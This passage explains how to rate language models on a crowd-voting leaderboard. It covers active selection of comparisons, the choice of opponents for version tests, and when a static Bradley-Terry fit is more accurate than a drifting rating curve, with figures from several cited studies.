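Choosing which comparisons to run can also reduce the number of votes needed. Yuan and colleagues' method favours pairs of models and prompts that have had few comparisons, pairs whose win rates are still uncertain, and new models. With GPT-4o as the judge, it needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random selection for the same accuracy, and over 50% fewer when new models were continually added. To estimate a rating curve, the site would also have to reserve some votes in each period for the anchors.

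The best choice of opponents depends on the question. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a company deciding whether a new version beats the old one. With 1,000 direct votes between the two, the estimated win rate was off by 1.5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 votes against other models and a plain Bradley-Terry fit, the error was 3.0 points, and more votes could not bring it below about 2.5.

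### When a static fit is better

For frozen versions, a static fit with one entry per version is the better choice because it uses every vote to estimate a rating that is constant. Most competitors on Arena have been frozen. Chen and colleagues classified 106 of 129 models from 2023 and 2024 as frozen, and 70% of the votes were between two of them. The adapted model would give those 106 models constant ratings anyway.

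A static fit is also better when the dates of all important updates are known and each version has enough votes of its own. Even for a floating name with unknown updates, a single average can be more accurate than a curve if votes are scarce. Suppose the rating rises steadily through the year and the analyst wants its value on the last day. The average is too low by half the year's rise, but it has less random error. With Coulom's drift, the curve is more accurate only if the rating rises by more than about 54 points over a year with 1,000 votes, or about 18 points over a year with 100,000.
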